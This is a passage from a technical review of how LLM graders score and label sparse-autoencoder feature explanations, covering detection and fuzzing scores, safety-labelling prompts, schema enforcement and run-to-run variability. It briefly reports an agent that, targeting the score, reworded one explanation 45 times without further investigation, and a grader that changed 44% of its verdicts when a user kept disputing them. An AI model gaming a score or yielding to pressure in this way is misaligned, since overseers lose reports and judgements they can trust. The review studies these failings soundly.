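The experts' explanations may have been worse. Nobody outside the project rated the three sets of explanations blind, so the claim that the experts' were better depends on the project's own criteria, which the experts were trying to meet. An expert who concentrates on rare cases can also miss the common ones. For one feature, the experts' explanation about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. A vague explanation would normally score near 50%, so this one may have misled the grader.

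Other cases are hard to blame on the experts. Delphi explained one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A grader that applied either explanation literally would accept every text containing "so far". The experts' explanation could then score much lower only if many of the inactive texts contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely in ordinary text. The grader therefore probably misapplied the experts' explanation, which was at least as complete as Delphi's.

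The experts wrote that another feature anticipates a next word related to applications. Their explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts are right about what the feature does. But detection tests whether an explanation identifies the texts that activate a feature, and correctly describing the feature's effect on the output may not help much with that.

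The embedding scores were almost equal across the three sets, which also suggests that the experts' explanations were on topic and lost most of their points when the grader, Claude Haiku, had to apply them. This is weak support, because embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings in the 2024 comparison. In that comparison, human explanations of 100 features scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B, so the tests evidently do not penalise human writing as such. The experts in 2026 probably scored lower because they qualified their explanations more and wrote more about outputs.

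Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that scores may have a ceiling because many SAE features can't be explained cleanly in one sentence. A ceiling could explain why the agent did not beat Delphi, but not why the experts scored more than 20 points below both on detection. Grading the same explanations with a stronger model would help show whether low scores come from poor explanations or from the grader misreading them. Odd-one-out tests, covered in a later section, avoid this problem because they don't use explanations.

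With the score as its target, the agent reworded its explanation of one feature 45 times for a gain of two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely amplified features to study their effect on the output, because doing so did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one outscored both Delphi and the agent. Some of that gain may be luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

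### Forty features and scores near chance

Another 2026 experiment compared three ways of writing labels (short explanations) for 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them. In one method, Sonnet 4.5 received the five texts that activated the feature most strongly. In the other two, it received descriptions of Gemma's internal activity on those texts, written by a separate network. Labels from all three methods scored close to chance on both detection and fuzzing.

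The experimenter blamed the first method's result on using different texts to write the labels and to test them. Labels based on the five strongest texts can miss what activates the feature more weakly, and the test used the texts ranked sixth to fifteenth. For one feature, the top three texts were about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand site, and the label described that topic. The seventh was a software release note and the eighth an article about an Indian bandit. But in the 2024 comparison, explanations based only on the strongest texts scored just 0.02 to 0.04 lower than those based on a broader sample, and explainers that saw 10 texts instead of 40 scored 0.03 lower. The choice of texts is therefore unlikely to explain a fall to chance by itself. The features may have lacked a common theme, or the grading may have gone wrong.

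All three methods scored near chance, so we can't use their near-equal scores to judge whether they are equally good. Including a few features with obvious, hand-checked explanations would have shown whether the grading worked. If those had also scored near 50%, the problem would be the test, and if they had scored near 100%, it would be the labels or the features.

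## Labelling feature explanations as safety-related: prompts and schemas

A safety label can't be checked against recorded activations, as answers in detection and fuzzing can. In two 2026 studies, a language model read only the features' explanations and judged whether each feature was related to safety. Both studies depend on how the prompt defines safety and on a program being able to parse the model's reply.

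### Yes or no, without a definition

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted a small training set that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. They selected prompts that together activate as many safety-related features as possible, so they needed a list of such features. They took the features from a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and the explanations of those features from Neuronpedia.

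For one version of the list, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received batches of feature numbers with their explanations, at temperature 0 and with its reasoning mode off. Its instructions for each feature were to "judge whether it is a safety-related feature" and to output only JSON, a text format that programs can read, such as {"12": "yes", "13": "no"}. The prompt did not define "safety-related". The model labelled 11,470 of the 129,130 features "yes", or about 9%.

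The main method in the paper uses no grader. It compares how often a feature is active in harmful prompts, from a dataset called TRIDENT-Edge, and in ordinary instructions, from one called Alpaca:

score = ln(pₕ / (1 − pₕ)) − ln(pₒ / (1 − pₒ))

Here pₕ is the share of harmful prompts that activate the feature, and pₒ is the share of ordinary ones. (The full formula adds a small constant to avoid the logarithm of zero.) Every feature with a score above 0 goes on the list. If feature 2,041 (maximum permitted amounts) were active in 2% of harmful prompts and 1% of ordinary ones, it would score 0.70 and count as safety-related. With such a low threshold, slight differences in wording between the datasets also put unrelated features on the list. Li and colleagues mention one about roles in academia, which harmful prompts often activate because they ask the model to play an academic.

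The activation-based list has 54,390 features, 70% of all those that TRIDENT-Edge activates. The grader's list has 8,718 features that TRIDENT-Edge activates, and 7,509 of them are on both lists. The overlap is 14% of the activation-based list and 86% of the grader's. Features picked at random would be on the activation-based list 70% of the time, so 86% is not much better than chance. Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.05. We can learn little from this low kappa about whether the grader was right, because the lists differ so much in length that kappa would have been only 0.10 even if all 8,718 of the grader's features had been on the activation-based list.

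The pattern was similar for OR-Bench, a dataset of harmless prompts that look harmful. The activation-based list included 69% of the grader's features, compared with 47% expected by chance.

### What the training results say about the labels

Li and colleagues then used each list to build a training set of 2,400 examples, half from TRIDENT-Edge and half based on OR-Bench prompts that other models had rewritten. They trained two models on each set.

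| Model | List used | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation-based | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grader's | 4.5% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Activation-based | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Grader's | 8.9% | 18.8% |

Safety was about the same with both lists, but the grader's list led to more needless refusals, especially in Llama. The paper concludes that the grader's labels are an accurate guide for choosing harmful prompts. This is weak evidence, because 2,400 prompts drawn at random from TRIDENT-Edge, with no feature labels at all, reduced Llama's unsafe answers to 2.3%. (They also made it refuse about half of the harmless prompts.)

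The additional refusals do not show that the labels were wrong, either. The main method used the activation-based scores to break ties between equally useful prompts, while the grader's version took whichever prompt came first. The harmful prompts chosen with the activation-based list also activated 92% of the grader's safety features, so choosing prompts to match the grader's own list could activate few more of them. Even an accurate list of safety features may be a poor tool for choosing training data.

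### What counts as safety?

A direct check would compare the grader's labels with human ones. Li and colleagues hand-labelled the 50 features with the highest activation-based scores and the 50 with the lowest, and counted 40 of the top 50 and none of the bottom 50 as safety-related. They do not report how DeepSeek labelled the same features.

Some of the 40 are clearly safety-related, such as features about biological weapons or self-harm. Others depend on the definition. The feature with the highest score has the explanation "references to copyright and legal implications related to media content". A company worried about its chatbot reproducing song lyrics would want it on the list, while a researcher looking for features linked to physical harm would not. DeepSeek also labelled "References to women's health and reproductive rights" as safety-related, which makes sense if safety covers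 every sensitive topic, but not if it covers only harmful ones. The prompt didn't define safety, so DeepSeek may have applied different definitions in different batches. Readers therefore can't tell what "safety-related" means in the claim that a model has 11,470 safety-related features.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, gave their grader more guidance. Their method, SAILS, uses SAE features as a starting point for training a model to be safer. It selects features whose activity differs between safe and unsafe answers, and a grader then reads the features' Neuronpedia explanations and judges which features concern safety. The grader, a small open-weight model (Qwen 2.5 7B), receives one explanation at a time, together with a list of eight topics: harmful content, deception, privacy leakage, dangerous or illegal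 advice, emotional manipulation, bias, refusals, and moral judgement.

The SAILS list would settle only some of the cases above. The last column here is based on a reading of that list, not on a grader's output.

| Explanation (shortened) | Hand label in Li and colleagues | Covered by the SAILS list? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Safety | Yes, as harmful content |
| Loopholes in laws | Safety | Probably, as illegal advice |
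| Copyright and media | Safety | Only if infringement counts as illegal advice |
| Reproductive rights | Safety | Not by name, perhaps as moral judgement |
| Elections and governance | Safety | Not by name |

The SAILS prompt also says that safety-related features "may include but are not limited to" these topics, so the grader can still answer yes to the last two. The paper's examples suggest a broad reading. One of them, "Legal considerations and regulations", could describe a feature that is active on tax forms. Adding exclusions to the prompt would help more than adding topics. For instance, the prompt could state that a feature about law counts only if it concerns breaking the law, and then give a few borderline explanations with the right answers.

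Wang and colleagues report that five graders agreed fairly well (an ICC of 0.74), but those graders were rating the harmfulness of chatbot answers, not labelling features. Neither study compares its feature labels with labels given by people, although the SAFER study made that kind of comparison for safety ratings.

### A good label for a bad explanation

Even with a perfect definition, a label is unreliable if the explanation it is based on is wrong. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no clear common theme. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the features had both a clear theme and an accurate explanation. The share may be higher in the two safety studies, which used smaller SAEs from other models.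 But if it is anywhere near as low, most of their labels describe Neuronpedia's explanation rather than the feature.

Feature 32,720 in the hand-labelled list may be an example. Its explanation is "words related to pedicure and related beauty treatments", and Li and colleagues labelled it generic, as any reader of the explanation would. Yet it has one of the 50 highest activation-based scores. Perhaps the feature responds to the letters "ped", which also begin "pedophilia". A grader that sees only the explanation can't check this, but one that also saw a few of the harmful prompts that activated the feature probably could.

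### Comparing two explanations in three tokens

SAEVerbalizer is a model trained to explain a feature directly from its direction in the network, without seeing any texts. To test it, Meng and colleagues had a grader, Qwen3-30B, compare each new explanation with the one on Neuronpedia. The grader ran at temperature 0 and had to answer YES or NO in at most three tokens. Grading this way takes little compute and the answer is easy to read, but the grader has no room to give a reason. If it started with "Based on the", the limit would cut it off before the answer.

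Unlike the DeepSeek prompt, this one defines its criterion. The grader should answer YES if the explanations are synonyms, overlap strongly, or have a strong direct association, or if one covers a subset of the other. It should answer NO only if they are "meaningfully unrelated". This rule is lenient enough that "upper limits on quantities" and "rules and regulations" would probably get a YES for feature 2,041, although the second would be much worse at predicting when the feature is active.

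The best version of SAEVerbalizer agreed with Neuronpedia on 80.5% of features in one test set, and on 52.3% and 56.1% in two others. The same model without the training scored between 1.2% and 2.5%, so the grader evidently does not output YES every time. But a stricter prompt would lower the percentages for the same explanations, so these figures can't be compared with agreement rates from other studies.

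### Instructing, retrying and constraining

A program has to turn each reply into data. A schema lists the program's requirements for a reply, such as which fields it must contain, whether each field is text or a number, and what range the numbers can have. A reply that meets these requirements is schema-valid. Researchers can use three main methods, alone or together, to get schema-valid replies.

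**Instructing** means describing the format in the prompt. All the graders above received such instructions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which tested graders on other tasks, found that most models could include the requested JSON somewhere in their replies, but few consistently returned only the JSON. A program that searches the reply for the JSON can therefore read many answers that a program accepting only JSON would reject. Some errors are harder to repair. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, sometimes left out a closing bracket or put spaces inside a verdict, and a program looking for the exact word would miss a verdict with spaces in it.

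**Retrying** a failed call unchanged at temperature 0 usually produces the same failure, so researchers have to change the prompt, raise the temperature or make the batch smaller. The retried features are then graded under different conditions from the rest.

Retrying can also shift the labels. Suppose a grader using sampled decoding is equally likely to output yes or no for a feature, but 98% of its yes replies are readable and only 80% of its no replies are, because the no replies contain longer explanations and more often run out of tokens. If the program retries until it gets a readable reply, the chance that the final label is yes is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.40), or 55%.

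**Constrained decoding** stops the model from writing an invalid reply. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, describes the usual approach. Software converts the schema into a grammar, and before each token it blocks every token that the grammar does not allow. The model then chooses among the rest, whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

p′(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j), summed over the allowed tokens j

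Suppose the grader assigns a feature's possible labels probabilities of 0.5 for "unclear", 0.3 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes". If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", the probabilities are rescaled to 0.6 for "no" and 0.4 for "yes", and greedy decoding returns "no". The stored label doesn't show that "unclear" was the most probable answer. Adding "unclear" to the allowed labels would solve this.

Constrained decoding can also distort comparisons between graders. *ClaimDB* has three possible labels, so a constrained model that guesses at random gets 33% right. An unconstrained model gets no credit for a correct judgement if its output is misformatted.

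### A valid record that is wrong

Here is a possible record for feature 2,041, from a study with a cut-off of 0.5:

```
{
  "feature": 2041,
  "reason": "Covers doses and lift loads, but also bags and essays",
  "score": 0.55,
  "confidence": 0.80,
  "label": "yes"
}
```

Suppose the grader returns the same record with the label "no". The record is still schema-valid, because every field is present, both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and "no" is an allowed label. But the score of 0.55 is above the cut-off, so the label should be "yes". Constrained decoding would not normally prevent this error, because a typical schema checks each field separately. The JSON Schema standard has conditional rules that could link the label to the score, but the constrained modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the standard, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting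 data from documents.

The simplest fix is to leave out the label and have the program calculate it from the score. But collecting both fields lets researchers count the contradictions. A contradiction may mean that the grader used its own cut-off of 0.6 or that its score is unreliable, and a high count would suggest that the prompt doesn't explain the scale well enough.

The order of the fields matters too, because each token can depend only on earlier ones. In the record above, the reason comes first and can influence the score. The SAILS prompt uses the opposite order:

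```
is_safety_related, confidence, category, reasoning
```

Qwen therefore gives a label and a confidence before it writes any reasoning, so the reasoning can only justify them. Meng and colleagues also put the reason last in one of the prompts they used to select training data.

When the reason comes first, a long one can use up the token limit before the grader reaches the label. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of graders on other tasks, keeps the reasoning first but enforces the format, and it stops a repeat run if more than 1% of the replies are unreadable.

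### A confidence field that carries little information

Requiring a confidence field ensures that a model reports a number, but the number may not be useful. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), a small model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage of text. Constrained decoding forced it to include a confidence between the required fields of every answer. It used only eight different values, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.57 (0.5 is chance). Accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 rejected few answers and raised accuracy from 80% to 82%.

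The stated confidences still looked well calibrated because most were close to the model's average accuracy. In the same way, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be rainy.

The model's token probabilities were more informative. Their average over the tokens of the answer had an AUC of 0.80. Their average over the whole reply, which included the schema's punctuation and a longer version of the answer, had an AUC of only 0.64. A fixed format helps because a program can then locate the answer. A simple classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on the model's internal activity did best, with an AUC of 0.88. Using it, they could accept 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy, while no cut-off on the stated confidence reached that accuracy.

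Larger models may report their confidence better, and judging explanations is a different task from answering questions. But the SAILS grader is also fairly small, and its confidence field would need a similar check before anyone used it to filter features.

### Missing, duplicate and wrong feature numbers

Labelling 129,130 features takes 129,130 calls at one feature per call, or 2,583 calls at 50 features per call. Li and colleagues do not report their batch size or how many replies failed.

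The DeepSeek prompt requires a label next to each feature number, so a missing answer does not shift the others the way it would in a plain list of ones and zeros, such as those used in detection and fuzzing. Meng and colleagues use plain lists when their grader judges several texts for one feature, and they tell it to return exactly as many values as there are texts. If it returns 11 values for 12 texts, the program can detect that one is missing but not which text it belongs to.

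Feature numbers bring problems of their own:

- The grader may skip a number. If the program stores only the yeses, the skipped feature looks like a no.
- It may give the same number twice, with different labels. Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last one without a warning.
- It may miscopy a number, for example writing 124,367 for 124,376. The SAE has 131,072 features, so the wrong number usually belongs to a real feature, which then gets a label meant for another.

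A program can catch all three by comparing the numbers in each reply with those in the batch, if it checks for duplicates before the JSON reader removes them. Numbering the items from 1 to 50 within each batch would also make the numbers easier to copy. A schema can require exactly the right numbers, but large schemas can fail. In *ExtractBench*, a schema with 369 fields produced no valid output, even in the providers' constrained modes.

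None of these checks would detect whether the other features in a batch affect the grader's judgement. A grader may label an explanation about copyright as safety-related when the other 49 features are about punctuation, but not when they are about weapons and abuse. The risk is greatest when the prompt doesn't define "safety-related", because the other features are then the grader's only guide to what the question means. Researchers could measure the effect by shuffling a sample of features into new batches and comparing how many labels change with how many change when they rerun the original batches.

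### When failed replies drop out

Unreadable replies can bias safety labels as well as fuzzing scores, because graders may produce them more often for safety-related features. For example, a grader may refuse to discuss an explanation about child abuse, or write a long warning that hits the token limit, but label an explanation about commas normally.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 features are safety-related, and the grader is right whenever the program can read its reply. If its replies are unreadable for 30% of the safety-related features and 2% of the others, the program will count 70 yeses and 882 noes. Researchers who drop the unreadable replies will report that 7.4% of the features are safety-related, when the true share is 10%. If they count those replies as noes, they will report 7%.

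A better report would give the range for the share, from 7% if all 48 failures are noes to 11.8% if all are yeses. When this range is too wide to be useful, people can label the failed features by hand.

### Does an enforced format make the answers worse?

No published measurement covers feature labelling, but several from 2026 cover other tasks, and their results vary widely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing it separately. Asking changed the accuracy of three open-weight models by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, an older model.

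*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that schema enforcement did almost no harm to accuracy. In a test of three commercial models on 115 items, enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The share of valid JSON rose by about 10 points for two Gemini models but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. Enforcement therefore does not guarantee a valid reply in practice, since a reply can still hit its token limit, for example. In the benchmark's main test of 21 models, every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

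The effect of enforcing a format depends heavily on the model, so researchers who want to enforce one should first test their own grader on a few hundred hand-labelled features, with and without the format. They also need to keep the raw replies. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies the problem in small models, records the prompt, the schema, the software, the raw reply, whether the program could read it and whether the answer was right. With such a log, researchers can tell whether a new schema changed the grader's judgements or only the number of replies the program could read.

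## Repeating the same grading call: greedy and sampled decoding

The DeepSeek grader that labelled 129,130 features ran at temperature 0, while Chen's fuzzing graders ran at temperature 1. Researchers can test whether a grader repeats its answers by sending it each input several times. The experiments below did this with models that compared chatbot replies, checked content for safety or screened job applicants. None of these models graded feature explanations, so how often they changed their answers is only a rough guide to how often feature graders would.

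### Fifty calls per question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models compared two chatbot replies to each of 29 questions and either chose the better one or declared a tie. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The table gives the share of calls that differed from the model's most common answer for that pair.

| Grader | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
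|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Few questions had a disagreement rate close to the average. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer all 50 times on eight questions, while on eight others more than 20% of its answers differed from the most common one. The experiment deliberately compared replies of similar quality, so answers would probably change less often in ordinary comparisons.

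The experiment shuffled which reply came first, apparently even at temperature 0, so the inputs were not always identical. On one question, half of GPT-4.1-mini's answers at temperature 0 disagreed with its most common answer. A perfectly repeatable grader whose choice depended only on the order of the replies would produce about the same result. Some of the 7.9% may therefore be sensitivity to order.

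The two models also scored each reply separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Repeated scores of the same reply had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, but the average scores of the two competing replies typically differed by less than 0.4. One score per reply was therefore too noisy to show which reply was better. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and both would probably have been higher if the replies had differed more in quality.

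### Three ways to count changes

Suppose a grader labels feature 2,041 ten times and returns seven yeses and three noes. Three of the ten answers disagree with the majority, which is 30% by the measure in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The flip rate compares pairs of calls instead:

flip rate = pairs of calls that disagree / all pairs of calls

Ten calls that split 7 to 3 form 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them disagree, so the flip rate is 47%. If each call returns yes with probability p, the expected flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. With more than two labels, it is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the probability of label k, and it can reach 67% for three labels. GPT-4o-mini's 13.3% corresponds to a flip rate of about 18%, assuming that its answers to each question split between only two of the three options.

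Some studies count the share of items whose label changes at least once. This share grows with the number of calls k, because each call is another chance to see a change:

share that changes = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a grader answers yes with probability 0.9 for every feature, its answer differs between two calls for 18% of the features, but changes at least once in six calls for 47%. These percentages therefore aren't directly comparable between studies with different numbers of repeats.

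Soft scores have the same problem. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. An early draft compared the range of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two repeated calls. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which looked like discrimination. But even without discrimination, normally distributed noise makes the range of six scores 2.25 times the difference between two, on average.

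### Four graders at temperature 0

*Pinned and Still Unstable* avoids the shuffling problem by keeping the order of the replies fixed. Four graders each compared replies from ten chatbots with a reference reply, making every comparison ten times at temperature 0. The prompts came from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Grader | Flip rate, Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) |
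|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The rates differ by a factor of about 40, although one cloud platform served all four models. Part of the difference could come from caching, which the experiment did not block. A service that uses caching returns a stored reply to a repeated request, which makes a grader look more repeatable than it is. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, so its rate could be higher or lower with normal settings.

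Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. It was often fairly evenly split on the other 12.5%, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time and only a quarter of the comparisons had a single run that differed from the other nine.

Averages over hundreds of prompts were much more stable than single verdicts. With every grader, the same chatbot came first in all ten runs, and no chatbot moved from beating the reference to losing to it. But chatbots with similar results did change places. With Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

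The four graders also gave scores from 1 to 10 to replies on MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations. They received each part separately, so a request such as "revise your previous answer" came without that answer. Gemini's repeated scores varied about twice as much on the second parts as on the first. A grader given only a vague feature explanation, such as "limits", also lacks context, and its scores may vary more for the same reason.

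### Scores change more often than decisions

Morla and colleagues ran one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on their own hardware at temperature 0. When they repeated an input, the model gave the same yes-or-no decision 99.5% of the time and the same score 97.3% of the time. In the hiring task, the model scores applicants from 0 to 100. They then repeated this task at six temperatures.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
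|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls with the same score | 98% | 74% | 64% | 41% | 38% | 27% |

Even at a temperature of 0.2, the exact score changed in about a quarter of the repeats. A change from 71 to 72 would count, so the rates in the table are too high for a study that only separates high scores from low ones.

Morla and colleagues could not set a temperature in the software they used for three hosted Anthropic models. Repeated calls returned the same score 56% of the time for Fable, 45% for Sonnet and 35% for Haiku. They compared these rates with the Llama results and estimated that the hosted models ran at temperatures between about 0.5 and 0.9. The estimate assumes that temperature affects all four models in the same way, which they could not check.

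### Borderline safety judgements

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested grading that is closer to safety labelling. Nine models judged mostly borderline cases from six datasets, covering unsafe content, toxicity, AI-written text and political replies. The researchers repeated each call ten times and counted how often the verdict differed from the first, ignoring one-point changes on five-point scales. The share of changed verdicts ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning.

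Some hosted models do not accept a temperature setting. The researchers ran those models at the default, so some of these rates may reflect sampled decoding despite the label "Temp0". An appendix to the paper explains the calculation with an invented example in which one of 50 repeated calls differs, a rate of 2.0%.

The researchers also added a random string of 64 characters to the prompt and told the models to ignore it. This raised the rate for all nine models, for instance from 2.1% to 5.7% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Irrelevant details in a feature grader's prompt, such as the feature numbers, could have a similar effect.

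A repeatable verdict may still be easy to change. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most repeatable of the nine models, but it changed 44% of its verdicts when a user kept disputing them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the most common answer in 5 of 20 cases.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides indirect evidence from 876 harmful requests. Four small open-weight models answered each request five times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 5% and 12% of the requests received more than one label at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1. These figures combine changes in the answers with changes in the grader's judgement of them. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed at temperature 0 did so because of the grader alone.

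### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

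A language model computes the raw value z of each possible token by adding up many products. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software may group the additions differently depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different raw values when the server is busy and when it is quiet.

These differences usually have no effect on greedy decoding, because the top token is far enough ahead. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. If "yes" has a raw value of 12.3401 and "no" has 12.3399, a tiny rounding difference can put "no" first.

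Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers sent an open-weight Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

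The researchers then rewrote the relevant software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. Researchers who run an open-weight grader themselves can use this method, but those who use a commercial service depend on the provider to offer it.

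Once two replies differ by one token, everything after it can differ too. A grader that writes several sentences of reasoning before its verdict therefore has many more chances to change that verdict than one that writes only a 1 or a 0. The graders in *Pinned and Still Unstable* wrote an explanation first, which may be one reason some of them changed their verdicts so often.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* lists other possible causes. A provider may spread requests over different kinds of hardware. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts, and other users' requests in the same batch can influence which parts those are. The experiment could observe only the graders' outputs, so the results can't show which of these causes mattered.

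### What greedy decoding hides

Suppose a grader that writes only a label gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for feature 2,041. Ideal greedy decoding returns "yes" on every call, so repeating the call doesn't show how close the decision was. The small variation that remains at temperature 0 doesn't help much, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to a gap of about 0.4 between the logits, which rounding would rarely reverse.

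With sampled decoding at temperature 1, the flip rate is 48%, so repeated calls reveal the uncertainty. Many researchers then take a majority vote. For five calls, the probability that yes wins is the probability of three, four or five yeses:

P(yes wins) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.6 this is 0.68. The table shows what happens if a researcher runs the whole vote twice.

| Probability of yes | Flip rate, single calls | Yes wins a vote of five | Flip rate, votes of five |
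|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 90% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 99% | 2% |

Voting works well at 0.9 but hardly helps at 0.6, where the label is least certain. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found the same pattern. A single call matched the majority label from all 50 calls 87% of the time, a vote of three matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 matched it 95%. For the less consistent half of the questions, it took a vote of 15 to reach 90%.

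When a grader writes only a label, a vote over a very large number of sampled calls gives the same answer as ideal greedy decoding, because both return the most probable label. The extra calls are useful for estimating the share of yeses, here about 60%, which is lost if a researcher stores only the winning label.

When the grader reasons before giving its label, a majority vote over repeated samples can differ from the greedy answer. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may lead to "no" even if most of the reasoning the grader could produce leads to "yes". The majority vote isn't necessarily more accurate, because the grader may make the same mistake in most samples.

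### One call, ten calls or token probabilities

| Method | Calls per feature | Information | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | One label | Hides close decisions |
| Sampled decoding | 10 | Estimated share of yeses | Costs ten times as much |
| Token probabilities | 1 | Probability of each label | Often unavailable |

Ten sampled calls give only a rough estimate of an answer's probability. If the true probability is 0.6, the observed share is typically off by √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Ten calls therefore can't reliably distinguish 0.6 from 0.5 or 0.75. With 100 calls, the typical error is about 5 points. Making every call ten times would raise Paulo and colleagues' estimated cost of grading a million features to nearly $60,000.

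Token probabilities give the 0.6 from a single call, but many providers hide them, partly because outsiders could use them to copy a model, according to *Jagged Judges*. They are also less useful when the grader reasons before giving a label, because the reasoning may have nearly determined the answer by then. "Yes" may have a probability of 0.99 even if another line of reasoning would have led to "no". Measuring how much the answer varies with the reasoning still requires repeated calls.

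A mixed approach uses fewer calls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends five to ten calls per item to find the borderline cases, then 20 to 50 calls for those cases only. For large sets of features, even five calls per feature may be too many, but a random sample of features is enough to estimate the average flip rate.

### What carries over to feature graders

Grades vary between repeated calls for the same reasons in any language model, whatever it grades. How often they vary depends on the model, the length of its replies and the share of borderline items, so a rate measured in one setting does not apply to others.

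For detection and fuzzing, we can calculate how much a given flip rate would affect a feature's score. A yes-or-no answer has a variance of p(1 − p), which is half its flip rate. If a grader judges n texts and its answers vary independently, the standard deviation of its accuracy over repeated runs is

standard deviation = √(average flip rate / 2n)

With a flip rate of 10%, the standard deviation of a feature's score across repeated calls is 1.6 percentage points for 200 texts and 7 points for ten texts. For the average score of 500 features with 200 texts each, it is less than 0.1 points. Repeating the calls would therefore hardly change a comparison between two SAEs, although it could change the ranking of individual features. The calculation leaves out the variation from choosing different texts, which a later section covers. Answers in the same list may also influence each other, which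 would probably make the variation larger.

Flipped answers affect a list of safety-related features more, because each label usually depends on one answer. If the labels of the 129,130 features had a flip rate of 0.13%, like Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, a second run would change about 170 of them. At 5%, it would change about 6,500, which is a lot for a list of 11,470 safety features. The true number may well be closer to 170, since many of the explanations concern punctuation, grammar or other things clearly unrelated to safety.

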